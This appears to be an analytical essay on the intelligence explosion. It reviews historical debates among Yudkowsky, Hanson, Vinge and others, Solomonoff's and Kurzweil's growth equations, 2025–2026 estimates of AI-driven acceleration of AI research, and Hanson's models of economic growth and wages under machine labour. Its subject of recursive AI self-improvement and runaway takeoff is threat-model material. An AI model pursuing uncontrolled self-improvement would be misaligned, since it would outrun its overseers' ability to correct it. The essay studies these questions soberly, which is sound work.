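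This is a serious problem for Yudkowsky, because feedback alone does not produce a runaway. A loop that returns less on each turn than on the last will die away. His best reply is that the chip designers' loop was incomplete because it still included people, whom nobody had sped up. That may be right, but then the history of computing cannot show how strong the complete loop would be. In a message to Hanson on 11 September 1998, Yudkowsky himself gave "no big wins in intelligence" as an example of a flaw that would probably count against every version of the Singularity.

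Max More questioned the step from human-level AI to superintelligence. Humans have had human-level intelligence for a long time, and cognitive scientists have not used it to make anyone smarter, so he asked why machines at the same level should do better. Machines might think faster, but people can also divide a problem among many researchers, and fast thinkers would still have to wait for experiments and work with slower people and organisations. He expected a "Surge" instead of a Singularity, with large improvements taking years, decades or even centuries, which would still be quick by historical standards.

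Vinge had no real answer to this. He wrote that if people can make human-equivalent machines, "there is little doubt that more intelligent beings can be constructed shortly thereafter", but gave no argument. On this point he told More only that most people doubted the earlier step, to human-level machines. Good's 1962 essay contains a better response. People cannot enlarge their brains or connect them directly to one another, but engineers could do both to a machine without any new theory of intelligence. This does not guarantee a better thinker, since a larger machine might have the problems of organisation that Good worried about. But engineers could try it as soon as they had a human-level machine, an option More's cognitive scientists never had.

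Gregory Benford, a physicist, objected that the equations for many processes shoot up to infinity until one adds a "resistive term" for friction or some other loss, and then they level off. He thought there was always such a term, because nothing works perfectly, power and support fail, and anyone who raced ahead would still depend on the physical world and on the people left behind, who might be envious or angry. Vinge replied that some barriers that seem fixed might be misunderstandings, and that superhuman beings would soon have their own infrastructure.

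Friction rules out infinite growth, which Vinge did not predict, but machines could still far surpass humans despite it. Benford's objection counts against an intelligence explosion only if friction is strong enough to stop machines near human level, and he gave no reason to expect that. Vinge's reply is no stronger, because superhuman machines would need factories and power stations run by people until they had built their own infrastructure.

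### Murphy's Counterpoint

In answering More, Vinge also raised an objection of his own, through an imagined analyst in 2050 who explains why none of these events happened and why this had been obvious all along. The analyst's explanation is "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law": a software system's maximum effectiveness increases only with the logarithm of its hardware's effectiveness.

If software improves with the logarithm of hardware, each equal step in software requires multiplying hardware performance by the same factor. If the first step takes hardware a thousand times better than the original, the second takes hardware a million times better, and the third a billion. Computers could keep doubling in speed at regular intervals, and software would improve by the same small amount each time. Larger systems would keep failing because of their complexity, and engineers would never manage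 to write the program that Good's argument begins with.

Vinge did not claim that the Counterpoint was true, and he admitted that he had no way to measure the effectiveness of software. Even if it were true, it might not prevent a runaway. If better software helped engineers improve hardware faster, the doublings would come closer together, and progress could still accelerate. The Counterpoint most weakens the case for a runaway if software stays too poor to help much with design, as in Vinge's story.

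He still took the possibility seriously. On 15 September 1998, after remarking that betting was "really foolish", he ranked the outcomes for Finney and colleagues. He thought the most likely was a very hard takeoff, starting in systems made of many small connected parts. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because nobody would learn to manage the complexity of software. Intelligence amplification tied for third with "Metaman", the gradual merging of people and machines into one global organism, which he thought would probably have a very gentle takeoff. He thought intelligence amplification might be slow to develop but might become explosive once it worked.

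Vinge wrote that he would bet on the Counterpoint if programmers went on specifying exactly what their systems did. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods for very powerful hardware, he thought the Singularity was probably on its way, and that in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. That period ended in 2013, about a year after deep learning took off. Engineers now train neural networks on examples instead of writing out each rule, and often cannot predict what the networks will do. By Vinge's test this counts against the Counterpoint, and his prediction is one of the better ones in the early literature. However, the change in methods shows only that programmers found a way around one kind of complexity. Trained networks might still need enormous increases in hardware for each further step.

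### One project or a whole economy?

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about who would get the gains if AI improvements compounded. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve itself until it was far ahead of everyone else, while Hanson expected improvements to spread through an economy in which many firms buy, sell and copy one another's work. Their 2008 blog debate later appeared as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), where "foom" is a nickname for very rapid self-improvement.

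Hanson opened on 12 November with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, so that tool A helps to improve B, B helps to improve C, and C helps to improve A. The company keeps nearly all its improvements secret and repeats the cycle until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. Hanson accepted that such cycles are real and contribute to growth, but he argued that they usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy. He asked what it would take to persuade an investor that UberTool had even a tiny chance.

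His test case was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. Engelbart understood the idea years before almost anyone else and led a skilled team working on it. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. He lost most of his funding in the early 1970s, and the team broke up. Its tools had not made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson did not think a few more key insights would have saved Engelbart, because most tools also need "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of toolmakers and users. If this makes UberTool implausible, it is unclear why a small team of AIs would be different.

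Yudkowsky answered that the rise of human brains had let one kind of creature take over the world. He said it differed from Engelbart's project in "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes one of the resources it works with. Engelbart's team produced better tools, but the people who had to think of the next tool had the same brains as before. Yudkowsky later titled one of his posts "Engelbart: Insufficiently Recursive". An AI that improved its own intelligence would also be improving its ability to make further improvements.

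Hanson was not sure he understood recursivity and could not see why AIs should build on their earlier successes more than human teams do. But Yudkowsky accepted all the factors Hanson had listed as affecting how far the best competitor gets ahead. The lead tends to be large when quality depends on a few crucial choices, or when past wins help a competitor win again. It tends to be small when firms need one another's products, share technical standards or cannot keep secrets. Hanson thought farming and industry had produced less extreme winners than the first living things because information had come to leak much more easily, and he expected this to continue.

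Each man's strongest example lacks something the other's includes. Engelbart's experience shows that early insight and a talented team are not enough, but nobody in his laboratory could redesign a mind. Human brains show that a better mind can be decisive, but chimpanzees could not copy or buy a human brain, whereas software is easy to copy. The disagreement goes back to 1998, when Hanson argued that AI needs many small insights that take years of reading and experience to accumulate. John Clark, another contributor to the list, asked what would happen if machines discovered even a billion small insights at an astronomical rate. This is a good reply to someone who denies that a runaway could happen, but it does much less to show that one project could keep the runaway to itself, since the insights might come from machines all over the world.

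By 2013 Yudkowsky was treating the intelligence explosion as a question about the returns from investing intelligence in more intelligence, and he called the study of those returns an open problem. The factors he had agreed on with Hanson suggest what people would have to measure:

| What to measure | Evidence that one project could pull ahead | Evidence that gains would spread |
|---|---|---|
| Source of improvements | A few design ideas account for most of the gain | Thousands of small ideas from many groups account for it |
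| The leader's advantage | It widens after each advance | Rivals soon catch up |
| Outside suppliers | The leader can make most of what it needs | It depends on other firms' chips, software and data |
| Use of the AI's work | It speeds up the leader's own research far more than anyone else's | Customers and rivals gain almost as much |

A hard takeoff might not put any one project ahead. For example, a single idea short enough to fit on one page could make every AI much better. If it leaked in the first week, other projects could use it too.

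## What do the equations of self-accelerating research show?

A few writers tried to work out with equations whether improvements compound. The simplest attempt is a series Yudkowsky proposed in 1996. Computing speed doubles every two years because researchers work to double it. If the researchers are programs that run on the computers they improve, each doubling still takes them two years of their own time, but after the first they do two years' work in one calendar year, and after the second in six months. Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years. *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity* (Papworth, 2005) reproduces a version in which Yudkowsky used then-current computing speeds and an estimate for the brain, and arrived at 2021.

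Each step takes half as long as the one before only if every doubling of speed needs the same amount of work. If each doubling needed 50% more work than the last, the steps would take 2, 1.5, 1.125 years and so on, for a total of eight years. If each needed twice as much work as the last, speed would keep doubling every two years and never become infinite.

Hanson replied in November 1996 that "Computer power does not equal smartness" and asked for a more detailed argument about the doublings. Eugene Leitl, another contributor to the Extropians list, thought hardware improvement was already levelling off, and that further progress would have to wait for nanotechnology once chipmakers could print no finer circuits. He was wrong about the timing, since the speed of the fastest supercomputer increased about 170-fold between the end of 1997 and 2005. In September 1998 Yudkowsky explained that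 he had meant the series as an illustration of positive feedback, not a technical argument. He agreed that nothing justified extending the doubling time forever, or assuming that AIs would have exactly the same abilities as people. But he still called the series a pessimistic projection, because it left out any increase in intelligence beyond speed.

### Solomonoff's equations

Solomonoff had published a more careful model in 1985, in which machine researchers cost money. In it, c is the size of the computer science community, including both people and machines, with the human community counted as 1. The computing power a dollar buys is x, which also starts at 1. R is the yearly spending on machine researchers. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community.

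dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

In the first equation, a fixed budget adds researchers faster as computing gets cheaper. In the second, the percentage rate at which computing gets cheaper is proportional to the number of researchers. Solomonoff assumed that the human community alone halved the cost of computing every four years, so A is (ln 2)/4, or about 0.173. Once machines equal the human community, c is 2 and the cost halves every two years.

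To combine the equations, differentiate the first, which gives d²c/dt² = R dx/dt. The second implies that dx/dt = Acx, so the right-hand side is ARcx, which is the same as Ac(dc/dt). That is the rate of change of Ac²/2. At the start c is 1 and dc/dt is R, so integrating gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Because the growth equation has a squared term, a large community that becomes ten times larger grows about a hundred times as fast, and c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive R.

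In the case that Solomonoff used for his forecast, R is 0.1, and the equation becomes dc/dt = 0.0134 + 0.0866c². The time from c = 1 to infinity is arctan(√(0.0134/0.0866)) divided by √(0.0134 × 0.0866), which is 0.374/0.0340, or about 11.0 years. Solomonoff printed 11.11. His figures for R = 1 and R = 0.01, 4.62 and 21.51 years, are also about a tenth of a year too high, which makes no difference to his argument. The same equation gives the path to infinity:

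| Size of the community (c) | Years from the start | Computing power per dollar (x) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 10 | 9.8 | 87 |
| 100 | 10.9 | about 8,700 |
| Infinite | 11.0 | Infinite |

Solomonoff started this path in 2025 because of the price of hardware. He guessed that a brain-sized machine cost $10 million in 1985, so the ten thousand he allowed for a whole research community would have cost $100 billion. With prices halving every four years, they would cost about $100 million by 2025. Spending $10 million a year would then buy a tenth of a community each year (R = 0.1), and the equations would reach infinity in about 2036.

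The wait for the software matters less than one might think. If the software had existed in 1985 and somebody had spent $10 million a year from then on, R would have been only 0.0001, but the equation would still have reached infinity after about 47 years, in 2032. In either case, human engineers do most of the work of making computing cheaper, and the machines become important only near the end. The harder assumption is that somebody would have written a program equal to a computer scientist by 2025, because that depended on the general theory, whose arrival Solomonoff had found so difficult to predict.

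He did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means the equations stop being valid as they approach it. He thought the critical assumption was that computing would keep getting cheaper, which had so far required radically new technologies, from vacuum tubes to large-scale integrated circuits. Several more were in sight, but for anything beyond them "we only have a faith based on performance of the past".

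He rejected the infinity but kept the rapid growth leading up to it, and thought it very likely that the community would grow at least a hundredfold in those eleven years. That growth has the same problem. For c to reach 100, computing must become about 8,700 times cheaper, which would take 52 years at the old rate, and a hundredfold fall in price has to come in roughly the last year before that point. Even if a hundred times as many researchers could design such chips, somebody would have to build new factories to make them, and the equations allow no time for this.

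### What happens when ideas get harder to find

Solomonoff's second equation also assumes that a given number of researchers can always cut the cost of computing by the same percentage, however cheap it has already become. The test that follows is the present author's derivation, not Solomonoff's. Suppose that

d(ln x)/dt = Ac/x^b,

where b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each time computing power per dollar doubles, the next doubling takes 2^b times as much research. In Solomonoff's own model b is zero. Dividing the new equation by dc/dt = Rx removes time and gives dx/dc = (A/R)c/x^b. Integrating this shows that x^(b+1) grows in proportion to c² once c is large, and therefore that dc/dt grows in proportion to c^(2/(1+b)).

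The community's size reaches infinity in a finite time only if that exponent is greater than 1, which requires b to be below 1. At b = 1, growth is exponential, and with Solomonoff's spending the community eventually doubles about every 5.3 years. If b is above 1, growth is slower than exponential; at b = 2, for example, the community eventually grows as the cube of time. Ideas can therefore get much harder to find without preventing a runaway, as long as the difficulty of the next doubling grows more slowly than the number of researchers a dollar buys.

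Economists usually add another exponent, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of one another's efforts. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls it λ, the "stepping-on-toes parameter". When λ is below 1, doubling research effort less than doubles the rate of progress. If c^λ replaces c in the second equation, growth explodes only when λ is greater than b. Solomonoff's afterthought about how quickly the parts of one machine can share ideas implies a λ above 1 for machines.

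Economists call the ratio of λ to b the returns to research, and a self-contained loop explodes when this ratio exceeds 1. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, cites a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues as the most detailed study of these returns in software. It concludes that the returns may be high enough for this kind of growth but that the evidence does not settle the matter. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives one reason the question is so hard to settle. Research effort and computing power grew together over the period the estimates cover, and some of the best ideas, such as the transformer (the design behind modern language models), bring large gains only with a lot of computing power. Crediting these gains to research alone makes the estimated returns too high.

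Research also needs equipment. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts labour at about 70% of American research spending, and suggests from this that a 1% increase in thinking raises total research effort by only 0.7%. If the number of machine researchers grew but laboratories and equipment did not, 0.7λ would replace λ in the condition, so the returns to research would have to exceed about 1.4.

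A self-improvement loop can sustain itself and still be slow. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) compared the problem to the first nuclear reactor, where each neutron led on average to 1.0006 more, enough to sustain a chain reaction. The neutrons doubled only every two minutes because some of them emerged after a delay. Without those delayed neutrons, the reaction would have died out. If immediate neutrons alone had produced the same multiplication, they would have doubled every tenth of a second. For AI, rewriting a program is a quick way to reinvest gains and building a chip factory is a slow one, so a loop that needs new factories to sustain itself would not produce a hard takeoff. The paper also described a loop that fails because performance rises only with the logarithm of the effort invested, much as in Murphy's Counterpoint, so reinvesting the gain adds almost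 nothing.

### Kurzweil's equations

Kurzweil's equations produce ordinary exponential growth, without a mathematical singularity. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book, defines W as the world's knowledge of how to build computers and V as computing power per unit of cost. It assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Knowledge therefore grows at a constant percentage rate.

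He then adds the resources that people spend on computing, N, which also grow exponentially:

dW/dt = c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t)W

W = W₀ exp[(c₁c₂c₃/c₄)e^(c₄t)]

Here c₁ to c₄ are constants, and W₀ sets the scale. W grows double-exponentially, meaning that its growth rate grows exponentially, but it is finite at every date. On Kurzweil's curve, $1,000 buys the computing power of one brain around 2023 and of ten billion brains around 2049, an average doubling time of about nine months.

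In this version of Kurzweil's argument for accelerating returns, the extra acceleration comes entirely from growth in spending, N. If spending stopped growing, knowledge would go back to growing at a constant rate. In Solomonoff's model, spending is constant and all the acceleration comes from the machines' own research.

Kurzweil knew that other equations lead to a different result. If knowledge, W, grows at a rate proportional to W^a, it reaches infinity at a definite date whenever a is above 1. He rejected this because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world of finite matter and energy, and because the historical data fitted a double exponential. The first reason rules out infinite knowledge, but knowledge could still follow such a curve a long way before reaching physical limits. The second reason is weak because a curve heading for infinity fits the data about as well.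 He had found that computing power doubled every three years early in the twentieth century, every two years in the middle and every year by 2005, and both kinds of curve can produce such shrinking doubling times.

His last version adds a term for the value of networks, so that dW/dt = W + W ln W. The growth rate now rises with knowledge even if nobody supplies more money, but W never becomes infinite. Research can therefore speed itself up indefinitely without meeting the condition for a finite-time explosion.

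### How strong was the feedback in 2026?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time. They mostly study a weaker outcome, "self-sustaining acceleration", in which AI progress speeds up without any growth in outside inputs such as staff or computing power. On their account, this requires the product of three quantities to exceed 1. Two of them involve algorithmic efficiency, which rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability.

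| Quantity | Estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency divided by growth in research effort | About 1 | Both roughly triple each year |
| Extra research effort from one more point of AI capability | About 0.09 | Anthropic staff's reports of their own productivity |
| Points of capability gained per unit increase in the natural logarithm of algorithmic efficiency | About 6.5 | The relation between models' scores and their training computation |

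Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. With the first and last figures fixed, each point would have to raise research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or 15%. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's engineers estimated in a survey that using Claude made them four times as productive, which implies a gain of about 9% per point, since the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated, which would put the true figure even further below 15%.

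But the threshold could easily be half as high. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but they also list a 2026 estimate that it grows tenfold when every stage of development is counted. If research effort still only tripled, the first quantity would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7%, which the engineers' 9% would exceed. Research effort may also have grown faster during the period that estimate covers, and Cunningham and colleagues describe their calibration as very rough. The return per point also seems to be rising, and 9% is an average over many models. In a 2026 note for METR, two of the researchers said they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

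METR then tried to measure the acceleration inside Anthropic. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR's assessment took eleven weeks and drew on interviews, confidential research and results from unreleased models. METR found that Anthropic's models had improved on benchmarks 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the reason, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times the pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is why their forecasts moved so sharply.

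Even a loop too weak to sustain itself could double the pace. The estimates in the table multiply to a little under 0.6, so each gain in algorithmic efficiency leads, through better AI researchers, to a further gain about 0.6 times as large. The total is 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …, or about 2.5 times the original gain. This series has a finite sum for the same reason as Yudkowsky's, but here the sum is the amount of progress, so the loop amplifies what people and money put in and then stops. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a "reproduction number" like the one for epidemics. Rapid progress can occur when the number is below 1, and a loop can pass 1 before anyone notices an acceleration.

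The figure of 1.9 is also a poor measure of how much faster the research itself is going. *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* (Linch, 2026) points out that AI does not directly give Anthropic more chips or data, so research work must have sped up by far more than a factor of two to double overall progress. This makes AI's present contribution look larger, but it also means that a lot of extra research produces a modest gain in overall pace. To detect a self-sustaining loop, METR would have to find that the pace kept rising while staff and computing power did not grow.

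Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the work AI does, using an Epoch AI scale that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic compiled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026 and sorted them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated them. By August, Claude "led" 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that leading means completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any measured area.

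An index of this kind could reach 100% without showing that anything had sped up, and Anthropic's own model produced the ratings. It is most useful as a check on Solomonoff's starting point, machines that can replace computer scientists. Such machines did not exist in 2025 and, by this measure, still did not exist in August 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar internal figures. The estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that take a person four to eight hours rose from 13% in March to 35% in October. The rate varied by job, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves finished models.

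Agents did much worse when they had to find the idea themselves. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, asked recent models to invent a training technique as good as one in a new paper that the models had never seen. With thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, the best attempt achieved 15% of the human researchers' improvement. The test covered only one technique, but it bears directly on b. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples, because agents have so far mostly found the easy improvements, like apples on the low branches. If agents cannot find the harder ones, they will speed up research only temporarily.

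### Experiments and computing power

Even agents with good ideas would need computing power to test them. Whether this prevents runaway acceleration depends on how easily extra thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this from AI companies' research computing and wages, and got opposite answers from two models. In the first, thinking and computing power are good substitutes, so machine researchers could keep accelerating research with the chips they had. The second accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments. In that model, substitution is nearly impossible, so even a million extra researchers would have to wait for more computing power to run their experiments.

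The second model sounds closer to how laboratories work. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. But a company may spend heavily on experiments because chips are cheaper than researchers, even if other approaches would work. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* lists ways round a shortage of computing, such as using small experiments to predict the results of large ones more accurately, or turning to methods that need less computing. METR found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck that would slow Anthropic over the following year.

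The bottleneck is most serious for a loop that runs on software alone, as in most of the 2025 and 2026 estimates. Solomonoff's loop ran through hardware. As the price of computing falls, his model adds more researchers, and the lower price would also allow them to run more experiments. That deals with the shortage of computing power, but each improvement then has to wait for the chips to be manufactured.

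## What did they expect to happen to growth, jobs and incomes?

Chip factories need builders, electricity and paying customers, so a research loop that depends on new hardware also depends on the rest of the economy. Most of the early writers said little about the economy except that it would grow very fast and employ few people. Hanson went much further and tried to work out how fast output could grow and what would happen to pay once machines could do people's jobs.

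### Growth in jumps

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), Hanson looked for a pattern in two million years of world output. Nobody recorded output for most of that time, but people lived close to subsistence, so population is a rough guide to output. The economist Brad DeLong had built a series on this basis. Hanson extended it with genetic estimates of early human populations, which gave him 54 data points.

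He then described the series as a sequence of growth modes, long periods in which output doubles at a steady rate. His preferred fit in the May 2000 revision has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | When it came to dominate | Speed-up over what came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | About 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | About 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | About 140 times |

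The speed-up for hunting compares it with the evolution of animal brains, the largest of which doubled in size about every 34 million years.

Hanson combined the old and new growth modes with the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a), where x is the output of the old mode and y is the output of the new one. When a is 1, the outputs add. A higher value makes the economy switch abruptly, and a value near zero spreads the change over a long period. Fitting the formula to the data gave 2.4 for farming, which competed with hunting for land and labour, but only 0.094 for industry, which grew alongside farming and improved it. On Hanson's fit, the industrial revolution was still only about half complete. This slow transition explains why the world economy of 2000 was doubling only about every fifteen years, even though the industrial doubling time was 6.3 years.

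Hanson then supposed that the next speed-up in growth would be about as large as one of the last three. Dividing the 6.3-year doubling time by each of those speed-ups gives new doubling times between 1.3 and 2.3 weeks. Even at 2.3 weeks, output would grow nearly seven-million-fold in a year. Hanson admitted that this was fantastic, but he thought a forecast of farming or industry would have seemed just as fantastic to people who lived before it.

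The evidence for such a jump is thin. Animal brains do not produce goods, so only two of the three speed-ups are changes from one economy to another, and two numbers can easily be similar by chance. They are also similar only if the data are fitted in one particular way. Hanson also tried adding exponentials together. This took four of them, including one with a doubling time of 58 years that he found hard to interpret, but it fit almost as well, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%. The next doubling time could be anything from under three weeks to four years, compared with fifteen years for industry now.

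Hanson's published estimates varied about as widely. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a short email announcement, Hanson (1998) expected the economy's doubling time to fall to between one month and four years. By May 2000 his estimate was about two weeks. The abstract of the final version, published that December, said the record "weakly suggests" a growth mode in which the economy doubles in days (Hanson 2000). He later settled on a month or less in *Testing My Growth Model*, where he conceded that the data on foragers and early farmers are "pretty poor".

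Hanson could not test his preferred formula against growth after 2000. Extrapolated, it implies that world output should have been growing by about 5% a year in 2000 and nearly 6% by 2025, as the industrial mode took over. Output actually grew by roughly 3 to 4% a year, so the formula put this acceleration too early. Hanson had already found its timing unreliable. When fitted only to data up to 1900, it put the previous acceleration too late, predicting that output would grow 22-fold in the twentieth century, but it grew 37-fold.

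Economists also disagree about what kind of curve to look for. *Does economic history point toward a singularity* discusses the hypothesis that until the twentieth century the growth rate rose roughly in proportion to output, so that growth sped up smoothly instead of in jumps. Hanson fitted a curve of this general kind, but the curve had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

*Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) found strong evidence that productivity, the output that people get from given amounts of labour and capital, rises by equal amounts rather than equal percentages, which is much slower than exponential growth. If productivity goes from 100 to 102 in one year, it will later go from 200 to 202 in a year, and its growth rate will have halved. This fits poorly with a model built from exponentials. However, *Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023)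 found that the yearly increase became larger around 1650, 1830 and 1930. So there may well have been jumps in growth, but Hanson's preferred fit has only one in the period where Philippon found three. Hanson's series also includes population growth, so his results and the productivity findings do not directly contradict each other.

### What fast growth would need

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used saving and investment to estimate that rapid growth was about a century and a half away. Four days later, he announced that a faster growth mode might arrive within fifty years, this time based on the history of output.

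In this model, the economy's growth rate is the share of its capital that people use to make more capital (s), multiplied by the return on that capital. For 1995, Hanson estimated the share at 34% and the return at 10%, which gives growth of 3.4%. People who expect to be much richer next year have less reason to save this year, so faster growth requires higher returns to persuade them to save. Hanson assumed, "somewhat arbitrarily", that investors keep half of what their projects earn and that the rest benefits other people. With his figures for patience, risk and population growth, the return needed is 0.016/(0.5 − s).

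| Share reinvested (s) | Return needed | Growth of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| 34% | 10% | 3.4% a year |
| 45% | 32% | 14% a year |
| 49% | 160% | 78% a year |

In this account, growth has no upper limit, but it depends on the returns from real projects, specifically the return on the worst project that anyone funds. An invention that makes a few projects extremely profitable changes little, because rivals race to be first, start earlier than they otherwise would, and use up the extra profit. To speed up the whole economy, an invention has to improve nearly everything that people invest in.

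Hanson argued that because of bottlenecks, no single technology was likely to bring about fast growth, though all of them together might do so over many decades. If electricity cost almost nothing to generate, for example, the economy would hardly change in the short term, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it. Computers were getting cheaper very quickly, but training people who understood both computers and a particular business was not.

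A machine that can do any job comes closer to meeting his condition than free electricity would, because almost every project needs labour. But the machine would still not supply land, raw materials or regulatory approval. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) considers an economy in which computers can do all economically valuable work. Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, which is essential for continued growth, from supplementary work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all the bottleneck work, and computing power then drives growth.

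Hanson's 1998 estimate to Finney was that if computing came to dominate the economy and kept growing at its usual rate, output would double about every two years, or grow by about 41% a year. No large economy has ever grown so fast, but this is far slower than doubling every two weeks. It is also a better forecast, because it rests on a trend measured over decades rather than on the size of two jumps, one prehistoric and one early modern. Its weak point is the assumption that computing could keep growing at its usual rate. A computer industry that makes up a small part of the economy can draw on the rest for steel, electricity and engineers, but one that makes up most of the economy would have to expand the supply of these as well.

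### Machines that help workers, then replace them

Economists had recognised since David Ricardo in 1821 that machines able to replace workers could lower wages, but in practice machines had mostly raised them. In *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, Hanson tried to explain how both could be true.

His simplest model is a standard one with an addition:

Y = A L^α K^β M^γ

Y is output, A is the general level of technology, L is labour, K is ordinary capital such as factories and training, and M is computers that assist workers. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. The model's new assumption is that labour consists of people, H, and machines that can do their jobs, U, so L = H + U.

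As long as a machine worker costs more than it can earn, nobody buys one, so U is zero. The wage is then αY/H, so pay rises in step with output per person. Better computers raise pay at this stage because they make workers more productive. Once a machine worker is cheap enough to be worth buying, no employer will pay a person more than the machine costs, so pay has to follow the price of machines.

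Suppose that a machine worker costs $400,000 today. Hanson assumed that computer prices halve every two years, so the machine loses value at a continuous rate of about 35% a year (29% over a full year, because the rate applies to a shrinking price). Adding 5% for interest brings the cost of owning it to about $160,000 a year at today's price. A person doing the same work earns $40,000 a year, and pay is growing at 2.8% a year, as in his example before machines take over. The dollar amounts and the interest rate are invented for illustration.

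| Year | Yearly cost of a machine worker | Yearly pay of a person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $160,000 | $40,000 |
| 2 | $80,000 | $42,300 |
| 4 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| 6 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 8 | $10,000 | $10,000 |

Pay peaks at about $44,000 late in the fourth year, then halves every two years. Someone watching only wages would see nothing wrong until the machine was cheap enough to buy. Measures of what AI can do are also a poor warning, because even a machine that does a job perfectly has little effect on pay while it costs several times as much as a worker. Anthropic's figure of 26% for the share of research work that Claude led in August 2026 measures tasks and doesn't account for costs.

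Output would meanwhile grow much faster. Hanson set α at 0.25, β at 0.5 and γ at 0.02, and assumed that the population grows by 1.5% a year and general technology improves by 1%. Output then grows by 4.3% a year without machine workers, doubling in sixteen years, and by 45% a year with them, doubling in eighteen months. Growth is faster with machine workers because a quarter of production no longer depends on a slowly growing population, but on machines that become cheaper every year and that firms can buy in any number.

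Hanson called these estimates conservative because, in the model, faster growth does not speed up technological progress and expanding all inputs together brings diminishing returns. They are generous in other ways, because the model assumes that firms can produce any amount of capital instantly and that capital never wears out.

When Hanson did let technology improve with experience, the results became very unstable. If computers took over work that earned just 0.9% of output, the doubling time fell from sixteen years to thirteen months. With another 0.1%, the model had no steady growth rate, and growth kept accelerating. The model shows that the speed of growth depends heavily on how far production feeds back into technology, much as it does in the equations for research, but nobody can measure an economy accurately enough to use such a model for forecasting.

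In the simplest model, machines become able to compete for every job at once. Hanson's fuller version ranks jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers take the jobs in order, starting where the human advantage is smallest, and each job they do makes the remaining human jobs more valuable. In his example, the human advantage is three times as large three-quarters of the way up the ranking as it is a quarter of the way up. If output per person grew by 22% a year, the share of job types done by computers would rise from a quarter to three-quarters in about four years. His formulas imply that pay would fall by about a fifth in that time, while output per person more than doubled.

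These results depend almost entirely on the factor of three, which was only an example. If the factor were a million, the same formula would give about 26 years, and pay would be far higher at the end than at the beginning. MIT Technology Review's *Human legacies when robots rule the earth* describes a gradual change of this sort, in which machines displace workers at a mild and fairly constant rate even though computing power grows exponentially. The falling price of computers is not enough to show which picture is right. That also depends on how widely the human advantage varies from job to job, and Hanson had no data on this.

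### Must wages fall?

Hanson himself described a way for pay to keep rising. Customers might value service from a real person, so some work would stay human however good the machines became. If such work kept one-fifth of labour's old share of output, the economy would still double every 27 months, and wages would again rise with output. Pay would start from a much lower level, but with growth that fast it would recover in less than six years.

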